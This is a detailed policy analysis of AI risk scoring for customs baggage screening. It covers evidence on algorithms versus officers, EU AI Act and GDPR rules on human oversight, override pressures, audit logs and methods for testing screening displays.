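In a study by Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), tax inspectors selected half the cases in a country's annual audit programme, and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. The algorithm's cases were 17 percentage points less likely to be audited than the inspectors' cases, and they led to 47% less detected evasion. Some of the difference in detected evasion may come from the audits that never took place. A customs service running the same comparison would have to make sure that officers open the bags the model selects.

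Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2021) explain that the algorithm checked firms' tax declarations and third-party data for inconsistencies and anomalies. In their early analysis, the algorithm and the inspectors found similar rates of evasion, but the inspectors chose larger firms and so brought in more money. According to early slides from EDI (2018), a research programme on development and institutions, the 52 inspectors often used private information, which was probably an advantage.

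A second experiment in Senegal had the opposite result. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared ways of valuing more than 41,600 properties in Dakar for a property tax. In half of the 94 neighbourhoods, officials used their own judgement. In the other half, an algorithm combined satellite data with property features that officials had recorded. The researchers also calculated values for that half with a version of the algorithm that used no input from officials. They judged all three methods against professional valuations of 2,289 properties.

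The algorithm reduced the average error by 45% compared with the officials' judgement when it used their input, and by 56% when it didn't. It did worse with their input because they entered wrong property features. In a separate test with photographs, officials undervalued expensive homes even though they had nothing to gain, so the main problem seems to have been limited knowledge rather than corruption.

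The officials kept some advantage on the cheapest fifth of properties. They were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue these and seemed to make better use of local information, especially when they met the owner or the property was rented. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the cheapest fifth to officials if the government wants to avoid overtaxing poor owners, and using the algorithm alone for the rest.

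Knebelmann and colleagues offer an explanation for the opposite results. The property algorithm learned from 4,916 professional valuations, whereas the audit algorithm had no record of actual evasion to learn from and resembled a risk score based on international good practice. The tax inspectors were also highly skilled.

A new customs score is likely to start in the same position as the audit algorithm. BAG-INTEL's overall risk, for example, still rests on expert judgement. At first, experienced officers may well choose bags better than such a score. After thousands of recorded inspections, a retrained system could choose ordinary bags better than they do, but the officers' local knowledge would still matter for unusual ones.

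### What can an officer add at the exit?

An officer who talks to the traveller, reads a permit or knows about a recent tip-off has information the scan lacks. How strong that information has to be depends on whether the system has flagged the bag.

In the earlier example, about 1 in 740 unflagged bags holds contraband. The officer needs evidence that is about 15 times as common among bags with contraband as among clean ones to raise that probability to the 2% break-even point. Ordinary nervousness is far too weak. If 30% of smugglers and 10% of other travellers look nervous, the ratio is only 3, and the probability rises to about 0.4%. A tip-off that names the traveller could easily be strong enough.

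To release a flagged bag with a 5% risk, the officer needs evidence that is at least 2.6 times as common among clean bags as among smugglers' bags. A calm manner is not enough, because with the same figures, 70% of smugglers and 90% of other travellers look calm, so the risk falls only to about 4%. If the image shows a dense block, a receipt for a carton of books might be enough, provided the officer can see that the books match the block.

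Officers therefore improve decisions most when they have a document, a specific piece of intelligence or a clear view of the suspected item. Impressions of behaviour can help them choose between two bags with similar scores, but seldom justify overriding the system without other evidence. The ratios for nervousness are invented, and customs would have to measure real ones by recording what officers noticed before each inspection.

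### Releasing bags that nobody has looked at

The main argument for releasing bags unseen by an officer is the shortage of staff. Dutch Customs' *Automated X-ray image interpretation* (2023), a slide presentation, lists that shortage among the service's challenges, along with growing numbers of declarations and inspections. Customs at Shenzhen may already release most arriving bags this way.

For most goods, these figures support releasing unflagged bags without an officer viewing the images. Reading the 9,266 unflagged images in the earlier example would cost about €12,400. If officers caught 18% of the missed contraband, as the screeners did with bombs in bags, they would make two or three finds. If they also wrongly picked out 3% of the clean bags, as those screeners did, the inspections would cost another €5,600. Each find would have to be worth about €8,000 to cover the total cost. Even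 if officers caught half of what the system missed, each find would have to be worth about €2,900. A large quantity of heroin might be worth that much, but a carton of cigarettes would not be.

Automated release may also treat travellers more consistently. In Dakar, differences between individual officials explained 34% of the variation in errors in property valuations. In a test using photographs, officials valued the same property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired. Customs officers may be similarly inconsistent, so a traveller's chance of being stopped could depend on who is on duty. An algorithm applies the same rule to every bag, but the rule can be unfair if past inspections were unfair.

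The drawback of consistency is that a system that doesn't recognise a certain kind of goods will release every bag that holds them, whereas officers with different experience will miss different things. If nobody looks at those bags, the goods never appear in the inspection records, so retraining on them can't fix the gap. The system's score may even seem to improve, because the records contain only the cases it can find. This is the best argument against releasing bags that no officer has seen, and it applies most to new smuggling patterns. It is based on how such systems learn, not on a trial that measured the effect.

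Having officers read every image to find new kinds of contraband that the software misses would take a lot of time, and they might not recognise a new pattern on a scan either. Randomly inspecting unflagged bags is a more direct check, but it is slow. Suppose 1 in 1,000 unflagged bags holds a new kind of contraband. Customs would have a 63% chance of finding at least one in 1,000 random inspections, which would take about 83 hours of work. At one inspection an hour, 12 hours a day, completing them would take about 12 weeks. Intelligence from other airports or a police seizure would often reveal the pattern sooner, and customs could then have officers look at all images from the flights concerned until it has retrained the software.

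### Different arrangements for different bags

A customs service can use different arrangements for different bags. In its presentation, Dutch Customs asks for one user interface that supports fully automated, partly automated and human interpretation of images. The following division, based on the evidence above, is one proposal for using such an interface where the law allows the system to decide alone. Nobody has tested it in a baggage hall.

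| Bag | Handling | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for goods that officers recognise well, such as cartons of cigarettes | The officer resolves the alarm on screen | Officers can reject many false alarms in seconds |
| Flagged for goods that are hard to recognise, such as powders | Straight to a dog or a manual inspection | Looking at the image is likely to discard correct alarms |
| Not flagged, with a valid score | Release unseen, except for random inspections and bags that officers pick on other evidence | Reading every image yields few finds for the time |
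| Scan failed | The officer checks the bag's other records and orders a new scan or an inspection if needed | The system has no basis for a release |
| Suspected goods that the software does not cover | The officer reads the image and questions the traveller | A low score says nothing about these goods |

Suppose half of the 44 alarms per hour concern goods that are hard to recognise. With no dog on duty, inspecting those 22 bags takes 110 minutes. Looking at images of the other 22 for 20 seconds each takes about 7 minutes. If officers then open a quarter of those bags, the searches take about 28 minutes. One random inspection brings the total to 150 minutes, or 83% of three officers' time. Inspecting every flagged bag would take 122% of their time.

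The arrangement still fails when three flights land together and produce 44 alarms in 20 minutes, because the officers can open only 12 bags in that time. Half of the alarms would send 22 travellers straight to inspection, and at least 10 of them would have to wait or leave unchecked. Unless customs ranks the bags beforehand, which ones are opened depends on which travellers reach the exit first.

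## What gives the officer real final authority?

Customs rules give the officer formal authority to decide whether to inspect or release a bag. Effective authority is the practical ability to decide against the system's suggestion. An officer loses this ability when other flagged travellers are nearing the exit, when the screen gives no reason for the alarm, or when a supervisor questions decisions to release bags but never decisions to inspect them.

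Effective authority depends on five conditions. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, expressly covers three of them for systems it classifies as high-risk.

| Condition | In a baggage hall | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The officer can study the image before the traveller leaves | Not mentioned |
| Information | The officer sees the reason for the alarm and what the scan did not cover | People must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
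| Competence | The officer can recognise the suspected goods | The user organisation must assign competent, trained people |
| Power to depart from the advice | The officer can release a flagged bag and open an unflagged one | People must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output |
| No penalty for reasonable departures | Managers judge a decision by what the officer could know at the time | Not mentioned |

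These duties come from Articles 14 and 26. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, requires developers to design a high-risk system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The law therefore also regulates the officer's screen.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, but awareness did not protect the screeners in the miscue experiment. The article requires all of these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much it requires for an officer with five seconds per bag is open to argument. Article 26 adds that overseers need authority and "the necessary support". A court could interpret that support to include enough colleagues for an officer to look at a bag properly, but this is not explicit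 in the text.

### Does the AI Act cover a baggage score?

"High-risk" is a legal category here, unrelated to a bag's risk score. Annex III of the Act lists the uses in this category. The two entries that could matter for customs are point 6, on law enforcement, and point 7, on migration, asylum and border control.

Under Recital 59, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. But customs services also investigate crimes, so the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) consider what the authority is doing rather than its name. A risk system that helps customs officers judge whether goods break food safety or product rules falls outside point 6 of Annex III. If customs also uses the system to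 detect criminal offences, it is high-risk when that use is listed in point 6, such as profiling people in the course of detecting crime.

A baggage scanner does both jobs, because the same scan may reveal an undeclared sausage or cocaine. However, looking for cocaine is not enough to make the system high-risk. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples, places software that detects objects such as weapons and suspicious parcels outside point 6. Software that only draws a frame around possible tobacco or drugs closely resembles that example.

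A bag-scoring system's classification can change when the score includes data about the traveller. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives the example of a system that flags vehicles for unusually long journeys. The system falls outside point 7 if it sends the vehicles to a technical inspection, even if guards then routinely check the passengers. It is high-risk if it reports that a named traveller is a migration risk. By analogy, a suitcase's score does not become a score for its owner just because officers stop the owner, but it might if it included the owner's links to drug crime.

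BAG-INTEL's overall risk includes external intelligence of this kind. Its merging step uses no AI, but that would probably not keep the planned tool out of the high-risk class, because *Risk-based Customs' Intrusive Inspection Decision Making* describes the whole tool as an AI tool. One of the Commission's border examples combines an AI model with an ordinary rule-based program, and the Commission treats the two together as high-risk because their joint purpose is to assess a person. Systems that profile people also cannot use the exemptions for minor or preparatory tasks.

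A score based on the scan alone is thus probably outside Annex III, while a score that includes a profile of the traveller may well be inside it. A customs service that keeps the scan score separate from the profile has less to comply with, but officers would then have to combine the evidence themselves. These conclusions are interpretations of a draft from May 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

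Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The Commission considers cargo risk systems to be outside the ban, partly because they use verifiable facts about the goods and partly because a person reviews the result before any customs control. A system that picked out travellers using only a personal profile, with no information about the bag, would come much closer to being banned.

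The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, delayed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply if their design changes significantly, and those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A customs service that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 could therefore use it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

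The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for AI systems, which covers quality management. Developers therefore have no harmonised standard for human oversight yet.

### When the score is already the decision

Data protection law limits automated decisions whether or not the AI Act applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. EU or national law can authorise exceptions, with safeguards. When customs prevents or investigates crimes, national laws implementing the EU's Law Enforcement Directive apply instead, and they contain a similar ban.

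A single five-minute search does not seem to affect a traveller significantly, since customs may search bags at random and a random search takes just as long. There is a stronger case that the effect is significant for someone whom the same profile singles out on every trip, or who misses a train because of the search. This matters for the proposal to send powders straight to inspection without a look at the image, because that is an automated decision. Customs would want a clear legal basis before adopting it.

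A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an officer taps a button to make it. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, but the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

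If officers open nearly every flagged bag, a traveller could use the same argument and claim that the system had decided. The argument is much weaker if officers dismiss most alarms after looking at the image. The comparison with SCHUFA is limited because the Court was worried that people would lose their right to an explanation when one company calculates the score and another acts on it, whereas a customs service may do both. The case also concerned loans, so it does not settle whether a bag search is significant enough for the same rule to apply.

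#### Passenger records

Stricter rules apply to Passenger Name Records, one of the outside sources in BAG-INTEL's design. In June 2022 the Court upheld the EU directive on these records but interpreted it narrowly, in a case brought by the Belgian human rights organisation Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19). Authorities may use the records only against terrorism and serious crime. That includes drug trafficking but not failing to declare cheese, so customs can't add the records to every bag's score for every kind of goods.

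A person must also review each match individually before the authorities act on it, and the result of that review takes precedence over the machine's. This review is necessary because, according to figures for 2018 and 2019 cited in the judgment, at least five in six of the people the automated checks identified were false matches.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the assessment criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. This affects the plan to refine BAG-INTEL with the results of past inspections. If those results led the system to give travellers on a certain route more points, a person would have to review that change before it affected anyone. The ruling does not concern software that reads X-ray images, so it does not restrict retraining a cigarette detector.

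#### The American rules

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but the White House budget office set rules for federal agencies, including Customs and Border Protection (CBP), in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. AI is "high-impact" under the memorandum when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, and a way for affected people to seek human review or appeal. Agency officials can waive a practice if they justify the waiver in writing.

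"Principal basis" raises much the same question as "draws strongly". CBP officers who read a flight's CT images themselves, with hours to do so, have their own basis for deciding. If software chose which images they saw, its output would carry more weight.

### Can a rule on oversight make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, such as spotting the algorithm's errors. Second, the policies make flawed systems acceptable, because an agency can answer doubts about a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who has the last word instead of showing that the algorithm is good enough. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence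 that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review and reject the plan.

The earlier evidence on accuracy partly supports the first point, though less so for officers who have information the machine lacks. Oversight serves purposes besides accuracy. A traveller can explain a strange object to an officer, and a court can ask an officer for reasons.

Green's second point is harder to answer, because a customs service that calls its system decision support without measuring how often officers correct it is doing what Green describes. The AI Act requires effective oversight, which could help, depending on how regulators check it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the screen has a "Release"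 button, but not that officers use it well.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that human operators absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title compares operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes, although confusing displays and automation had helped to cause them.

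An officer at the exit could easily become such a crumple zone. Suppose an officer dismisses an alarm after a three-second look because two more alarms are waiting, and police later find cocaine from that suitcase. The record would include the correct alarm and the officer's override, but not that 19 in 20 alarms are false or that customs had scheduled three officers for the work of four.

Somebody has to answer for a careless release, which is a good reason to hold officers responsible when the five conditions are met. When they are not met, the responsibility belongs to whoever set the threshold, the staffing and the default.

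### Defaults, countdowns and extra clicks

Authority can move to the system without any change in the rules, most simply through a default. In the earlier example, three flights land together and all three officers are searching bags for five minutes. About 11 flagged bags reach the exit in that time, and the default determines what happens to them.

If the default is release, customs misses some finds, but no traveller suffers from a machine's decision. If a countdown ends in "Inspect", the system alone has chosen the traveller, so the limits on automated decisions apply. In both cases the log should read "No decision" and leave out the officer's name. Otherwise those 11 bags appear in the statistics as human judgements.

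Requiring extra work from officers who disagree with a recommendation is a less visible limit on their authority. The best-known example comes from immigration enforcement, not customs. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next action in a person's case. In November 2024, the Guardian reported, based on training manuals, that staff who reject a recommendation have to give a written explanation and tick boxes for their reasons, while those who accept it only have to click a button and confirm that they have updated other records.

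The Home Office says, in a statement quoted by the British information regulator, the ICO, that staff consider each recommendation, can accept or reject it, and have no targets for either. It also says that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. Privacy International sent its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) to the regulator in August 2025, with several of the manuals attached. Both accounts can be true, since a system without targets can still make one answer quicker than the other. Neither account shows how often staff accept a recommendation because it is less work. Measuring that would require a comparison with a version in which both answers take the same effort.

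A required explanation would hardly have the same effect on a customs officer who searches bags personally. Typing a reason takes perhaps 20 seconds and a search takes five minutes, so releasing the bag is still much less work. For an officer in a back room, releasing it is more work, because sending a bag to inspection takes one tap and a colleague does the search. About 42 of the 44 alarms per hour are false, and dismissing all 42 with a typed reason would take 14 minutes. Sending ten of them to inspection instead would save the officer about 3 minutes and give colleagues 50 minutes of needless searching.

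It is still useful to record officers' reasons, because they show whether the officer recognised the goods, saw a receipt or ran out of time. The interface can ask for a reason without favouring either decision by offering one-tap choices such as "Books", "Receipt seen" and "Can't tell" whether the officer inspects or releases the bag. It could also ask for a typed sentence after a small random sample of both kinds of decision.

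#### What managers do with override rates

Managers can also shift authority to the system by treating agreement with it as good performance. In the example of 10,000 bags, an officer who recognised every false alarm would dismiss 697 of the 734 alarms, or 95%. If a manager capped overrides at 50%, the same officer would have to open 367 bags, at least 330 of them clean. Meeting the cap would take about 27 hours of searching.

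Judging officers by results is fairer but needs a lot of data. On average, 5 of every 100 alarms are correct, but chance alone can easily make it 1 or 9. An officer who finds contraband twice in 100 alarms may be as good as a colleague who finds it eight times. The comparison starts to become informative over several thousand alarms, provided both officers work on similar flights.

Override rates are more useful for judging the system than the officers. If all officers dismiss the same kind of alarm, the detector, the threshold or the training needs attention. Using AI to rate officers also has legal consequences. The European Commission notes that Annex III of the EU AI Act also covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate people's performance at work. A module that scored officers on their overrides could be high-risk even if the baggage score was not. A count of overrides in a spreadsheet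 can put just as much pressure on an officer, although it is not an AI system.

### Belgian customs officers and the computer's selection

In these examples, the officer at least sees the bag and chooses. Customs can also remove that choice earlier by deciding centrally what officers inspect. *Customs at a Distance and Abstract Police* (Lenjou, 2025) describes how this happened in Belgium, for traded goods rather than baggage. Lenjou spent three months with the customs administration, met more than 70 officers, and interviewed 39 people in customs, the police, industry and European institutions.

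First-line officers used to choose which goods to inspect, when and where, and then do the inspection. Now a central department in Brussels writes risk profiles, a regional team refines the resulting selections, a control room schedules the inspections, and first-line officers carry them out. One officer said that the first line "performs what the computer says". According to a regional director, officers may not inspect goods that seem wrong to them unless the inspection is on their schedule.

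These officers lack three of the five conditions to some degree. They can't depart from the system's selection by adding other goods. They complained that nobody tells them why the system picked a consignment. Their time is also short, because the slot for each control includes driving to the site and finding the goods.

The lack of contact also affects the central department. Its staff told Lenjou that feedback from inspections sometimes has too little detail to show whether a profile works. They want to know whether goods complied and why. Some learn this through informal contact with first-line officers, for instance when they prepare large operations together.

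Lenjou also describes officers as doing more than carrying out central selections. Regional teams bring local knowledge back into the selection. First-line work has also become harder, since officers need to know rules on everything from sanctions to cultural goods, and many in the administration consider it one of the most difficult jobs there. The study relies on observation and interviews, so it can't show whether central selection finds more contraband than officers' own choices did.

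EU law encourages this division of labour. The Union Customs Code requires controls other than random checks to be based primarily on electronic risk analysis. The word "primarily" leaves some room for officers to choose what to inspect, although one Belgian officer believed that Europe no longer allows this. The customs reform that the European Commission proposed in May 2023 would move the analysis further from the border. A new EU Customs Authority would analyse risks for the whole Union using a shared data hub and recommend controls, which national services would carry out.

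The most important power for officers to keep is the power to open a bag the system hasn't flagged. Apart from random inspections, only an officer's suspicion can catch what the system misses. If a customs service let officers open only flagged bags, they could decide whether to inspect those bags but would have no say over the rest.

### Bias, bribery and a second look

Officers' discretion also has a bad record. In 2000 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on the US Customs Service's searches of airline passengers. Among American women whom officers had already frisked, black women were nine times as likely as white women to be X-rayed, but less than half as likely to be carrying contraband. The officers were searching people rather than bags, but they were using the kind of judgement that a risk score is supposed to support.

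Belgian officers gave Lenjou a second argument against discretion. Several saw the divided process as protection from corruption. If different people select a container, schedule its control and open it, one officer explained, a gang would have to bribe the whole chain. The study didn't measure bribery, but the reasoning is sound, and it applies directly to a screen on which one person can dismiss an alarm with one tap.

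A central system does not remove bribery or bias. Whoever sets the threshold or edits the profiles becomes the new target for bribes, and a model trained on biased inspections will reproduce the bias. The practical aim is to let officers depart from the system's advice and to make sure someone else can see when they do.

An automatic log does most of this without slowing the officer down. For each alarm it can record:

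- the score, the frame, the software version and the threshold at that moment
- when the alarm appeared, what the officer opened and how long the officer had
- the decision, and whether an officer or the default made it
- the result of any inspection.

The log's record of when each decision was made matters as much as its record of the decision itself. It can show that an officer had three seconds to decide with three alarms open, which is the best defence against being blamed for a failure the officer had little control over. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and users must keep the logs for at least six months. Logs can also be used to monitor officers, so customs should decide in advance who may read them and for what purpose.

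Logs can also reveal bias. If officers open some groups' bags far more often than other travellers' bags with the same score, and find contraband in them less often, they are probably applying a lower standard of suspicion to those groups. Checking this may require sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets organisations that use AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

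Outsiders need a different kind of record. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, Dutch Customs describes what each of its listed selection algorithms does, the data it uses and its risks. Journalists and lawyers can use these entries to ask informed questions, but the entries don't explain why an officer stopped a particular traveller's bag.

The last safeguard is a second officer who reviews a sample of the dismissed alarms. Suppose officers dismiss 661 alarms in 10,000 bags. A colleague who later looks at the images from a random tenth of them, for 20 seconds each, needs 22 minutes in total. The bags have left by then, so the colleague can judge only whether each dismissal was reasonable. But if an officer dismissed the alarms on ten bags to help a gang, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of those dismissals was reviewed.

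For the bags with the highest scores, a second officer can check the image before the bag is released. Checking the top tenth of alarms, 73 bags, takes about 24 minutes in total, but someone must be available to do it at any moment. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, and allows exceptions at borders, so customs would be adopting this rule by choice. The second officer should see the image without the first officer's answer, because it is as easy to agree with a colleague as with a machine. If the two disagree, customs opens the bag, and neither officer has to justify the disagreement in writing while the traveller waits.

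## How can the display be tested before and after it goes live?

A customs service has to test a display in several stages. It can start in a laboratory with images whose contents it knows, but officers' decisions there have no consequences. Their decisions are real once the display is used in a baggage hall, although nobody knows what the released bags held. The stages should therefore include a period of silent running, in which the system scores real bags without showing officers the scores.

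| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Observing officers at work | How much time they have, what interrupts them, which devices they carry | Whether a new display would help |
| Prototype tests | Misread labels, awkward buttons, missing information | Whether officers find more contraband |
| Simulator experiments | Hit and false alarm rates with and without the display | How officers behave after months of mostly false alarms |
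| Silent running | Alarm rates at busy times, failed scans, late scores | How officers respond to the score |
| Limited live use | Finds, waiting times and staff time in real work | How much contraband still gets through, unless officers also open random bags |
| Monitoring | Changes after a software update or on a new route | Why something changed |

### What to measure

The most important figures are the joint hit rate and joint false alarm rate of the officer and the system, which are the shares of bags with and without contraband that officers open. In the earlier example, where officers dismissed most alarms, they opened 73 of 10,000 bags and found 17 of the 50 that held contraband. The joint hit rate was about 34% and the joint false alarm rate about 0.6%, compared with 75% and 7% for the system alone.

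A test that reported only the drop in false alarms would make this look like a success. But d′ is about 2.1 for the officers and the system together and 2.15 for the system alone, so the officers' look at the images added nothing. Customs could have raised the threshold until the system flagged 73 bags and found about the same 17. (The calculation assumes normal curves of equal spread, which is a rough approximation at such low false alarm rates.)

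Evaluators need to separate right overrides from wrong ones and report more than a single percentage. Officers in the example dismissed 661 alarms, of which 641 were false, so 97% of these overrides were right. But an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would score 95%. Two rates are more informative: the officers dismissed 92% of the false alarms and 54% of the correct ones. Bags that officers open without an alarm need a separate count, because a success rate of only 2% would cover the cost of those inspections.

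Decision time is the time from when the alarm appears to when the officer taps the screen. The slowest decisions matter more than the average, because if an officer usually takes 4 seconds but sometimes takes 30, some travellers will leave before the officer decides.

Two standard questionnaires cover the officer's experience. NASA-TLX measures workload on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The System Usability Scale has ten statements about how easy a product is to use and converts people's agreement with them into a score from 0 to 100. The average product scores about 68, and the score is not the percentage of users who were satisfied. Each questionnaire takes a few minutes and can help explain why officers avoid a display, but neither measures whether they open the right bags.

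### Watching officers and trying out prototypes

Watching officers for a shift makes some faults obvious. *D8.5 Lessons Learnt from Pilots* (2021), from the EU project TRESSPASS, describes three trials of risk-based border checks in the Netherlands, Poland and Greece. Most participants were border guards, who judge travellers more than baggage, but their screens had some of the same problems as a customs display.

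In the Greek trial, a guard had to press a button on a tablet each time a traveller's handbag went through the X-ray machine. The evaluators concluded that nobody could keep this up in real work. At 600 bags per hour, the guard would have to press the button every six seconds.

The Polish guards had a passport reader, a detector for face masks, a main screen and a mobile app, on separate and poorly integrated devices. Using them took a lot of concentration and distracted the guards, but the main screen still scored 3.9 out of 5 in the evaluation and the mobile app 4.4. Ratings of separate parts may therefore not show how hard the parts are to use together. A customs service should test the score, the X-ray image, the photographs and the handheld device together, with a queue of travellers.

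Prototype tests can start with a few officers and a clickable or even a paper mock-up. If a label confuses one officer in three, there is an 87% chance that it will confuse at least one of five testers. If it confuses one in twenty, the chance is only 23%, so a test with five officers can miss rarer problems. The tasks should include awkward cases, such as a failed scan or a wrong suitcase at the exit. Customs can also catch simple faults at this stage. The Polish evaluation recommended bigger letters and buttons on the mobile app, a change that takes almost no work before programmers have built the screen.

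### Simulator experiments

In a simulator, the experimenters know what every bag contains, so they can count misses as well as hits. A useful experiment compares officers without the system, officers with the display, and the system alone. The experimenters need the first group to tell whether the display helped the officers, and the system's own result to tell whether the officers improved on it.

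The Dutch part of TRESSPASS came close to such an experiment. In April 2021, border guards judged whether invented travellers might be planning to stay illegally. They assessed ten travellers with their current system, ten with a new main screen and ten with a new mobile app. Both new displays added risk indicators and a risk score. The guards then rated the systems, with 30 ratings for each.

| Average rating out of 5 | Current system | New main screen | New mobile app |
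|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Intention to use | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Trust | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The guards clearly preferred the new displays, but TRESSPASS judged their decisions to be about equally effective with all three systems. One likely reason is that the guards, by their own account, relied mainly on the interview about the traveller's length of stay, purpose and means. If the project had measured only satisfaction, the new displays would have looked like a clear improvement.

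Even the guards' preference is uncertain, because they all used the three displays in the same order. Practice could have made the later displays seem easier, and fatigue could have made them seem harder. Splitting the guards into six groups, each with a different order, would have balanced these effects. The guards were also a convenience sample, and specialists decided which invented travellers counted as suspicious. Customs can avoid relying on such judgements by scanning bags with known contents.

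Two of the guards' preferences are worth testing on a customs display. The guards wanted the most important risk indicators highlighted, and they preferred to see the information during the interview because seeing it beforehand might bias them.

Agreement with the system is as poor a measure as satisfaction. In the example of 10,000 bags, the system flags 734, so an officer who released every bag would agree with it 93% of the time and find nothing. An officer who inspected every flagged bag and released the rest, without looking at any images, would agree with it every time.

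#### The trouble with frequent contraband

Experiments usually contain far more prohibited items than real baggage does, because participants would otherwise see hardly any. The share of images with such an item was 24% in the miscue experiment, 25% in the ACXIS container trial and 30% in the metro study. With the detector from the earlier example, 77% to 82% of alarms would be correct at those levels, compared with 5% in a baggage hall where 1 bag in 200 contains a prohibited item.

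Tests with frequent targets make a display look better than it is. Participants have good reason to believe the alarms, so they act on more of them, and seeing targets often makes them better at finding the goods on their own. The hit rate is therefore a poor forecast for customs, although the test can still show whether officers recognise tobacco inside a frame.

A fully realistic test takes a long time. To include 50 loaded bags at a rate of 1 in 200, each officer would have to judge 10,000 images, which takes 28 hours at 10 seconds each. Simulating only the flagged bags, of which 1 in 20 is loaded, is much faster. An officer could judge 400 of them, 20 with contraband, in just over 2 hours at 20 seconds each. Twenty loaded bags are too few to measure one officer's hit rate precisely, but 30 officers would provide 600 judgements of loaded bags. The test would leave out the unflagged bags,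 and it would not reproduce the effect of six months of false alarms.

### Silent running

During silent running, officers choose bags as usual while the system records which ones it would have flagged. Customs learns how many alarms the system would raise when three flights land together, how often scans fail, and whether the score is ready before the suitcase reaches the carousel. This makes the stage worth running for weeks, even if the software did well in the laboratory.

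The results are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. Suppose officers open 500 bags on their own judgement and find contraband in 20, and the system had flagged 15 of those. The observed hit rate is 75%, but with only 20 finds the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. This rate also covers only contraband that officers already know how to find. If the system flagged another bag that officers released, nobody knows whether the system or the officers were right.

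Customs also has to decide beforehand what to do if the silent system rates a bag as almost certain to hold drugs. It could show a supervisor any score above a very high threshold and record these cases separately. This slightly weakens the comparison, but few customs services would knowingly release such a bag for the sake of a cleaner test.

### Learning only from opened bags

The same gap in the records affects any system that learns from inspections, as BAG-INTEL's is meant to. Suppose two routes each bring 5,000 bags, and 1 bag in 100 on each route contains contraband. Officers have always suspected the first route, so the system sends all 300 inspections there. The records then show about three finds on the first route and none on the second. Software that treats unopened bags as clean will attribute all the contraband to the first route and send the next 300 inspections there too.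 The figures would look just as good if smugglers came to prefer the second route.

A model can avoid treating unopened bags as clean, although no analysis can show what a search of them would have found. *GraphFC* (2023), a system for finding undervalued goods in customs declarations, separates the few inspected declarations from the far larger number whose outcome is unknown, and learns from both.

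The remedy is to leave part of the selection to chance. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), which deals with insurance claims, shows that a model can keep learning the wrong thing if investigators always pick the most suspicious cases. Picking purely at random avoids this but finds little fraud. A compromise in the paper is to pick cases at random, with each case's chance of selection proportional to its estimated risk.

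For baggage, that compromise would substantially reduce the number of finds. If officers could open 600 of the 10,000 bags in the example, they would open about 450 flagged bags and 150 unflagged ones, because there are so many unflagged bags. They would make about 23 finds, compared with 31 if they opened only flagged bags. One random inspection per hour would lose only about one find per 10,000 bags, but it would gather evidence on unflagged bags about nine times more slowly than the compromise.

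#### How many random inspections are enough?

Suppose officers open 3,000 randomly chosen bags that the system would have released, and find nothing. If 1 in 1,000 such bags held contraband, each inspection would have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing, and the chance of 3,000 empty searches in a row would be

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

or 5%. Customs can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 released bags hold contraband. A handy rule is to divide 3 by the number of empty searches.

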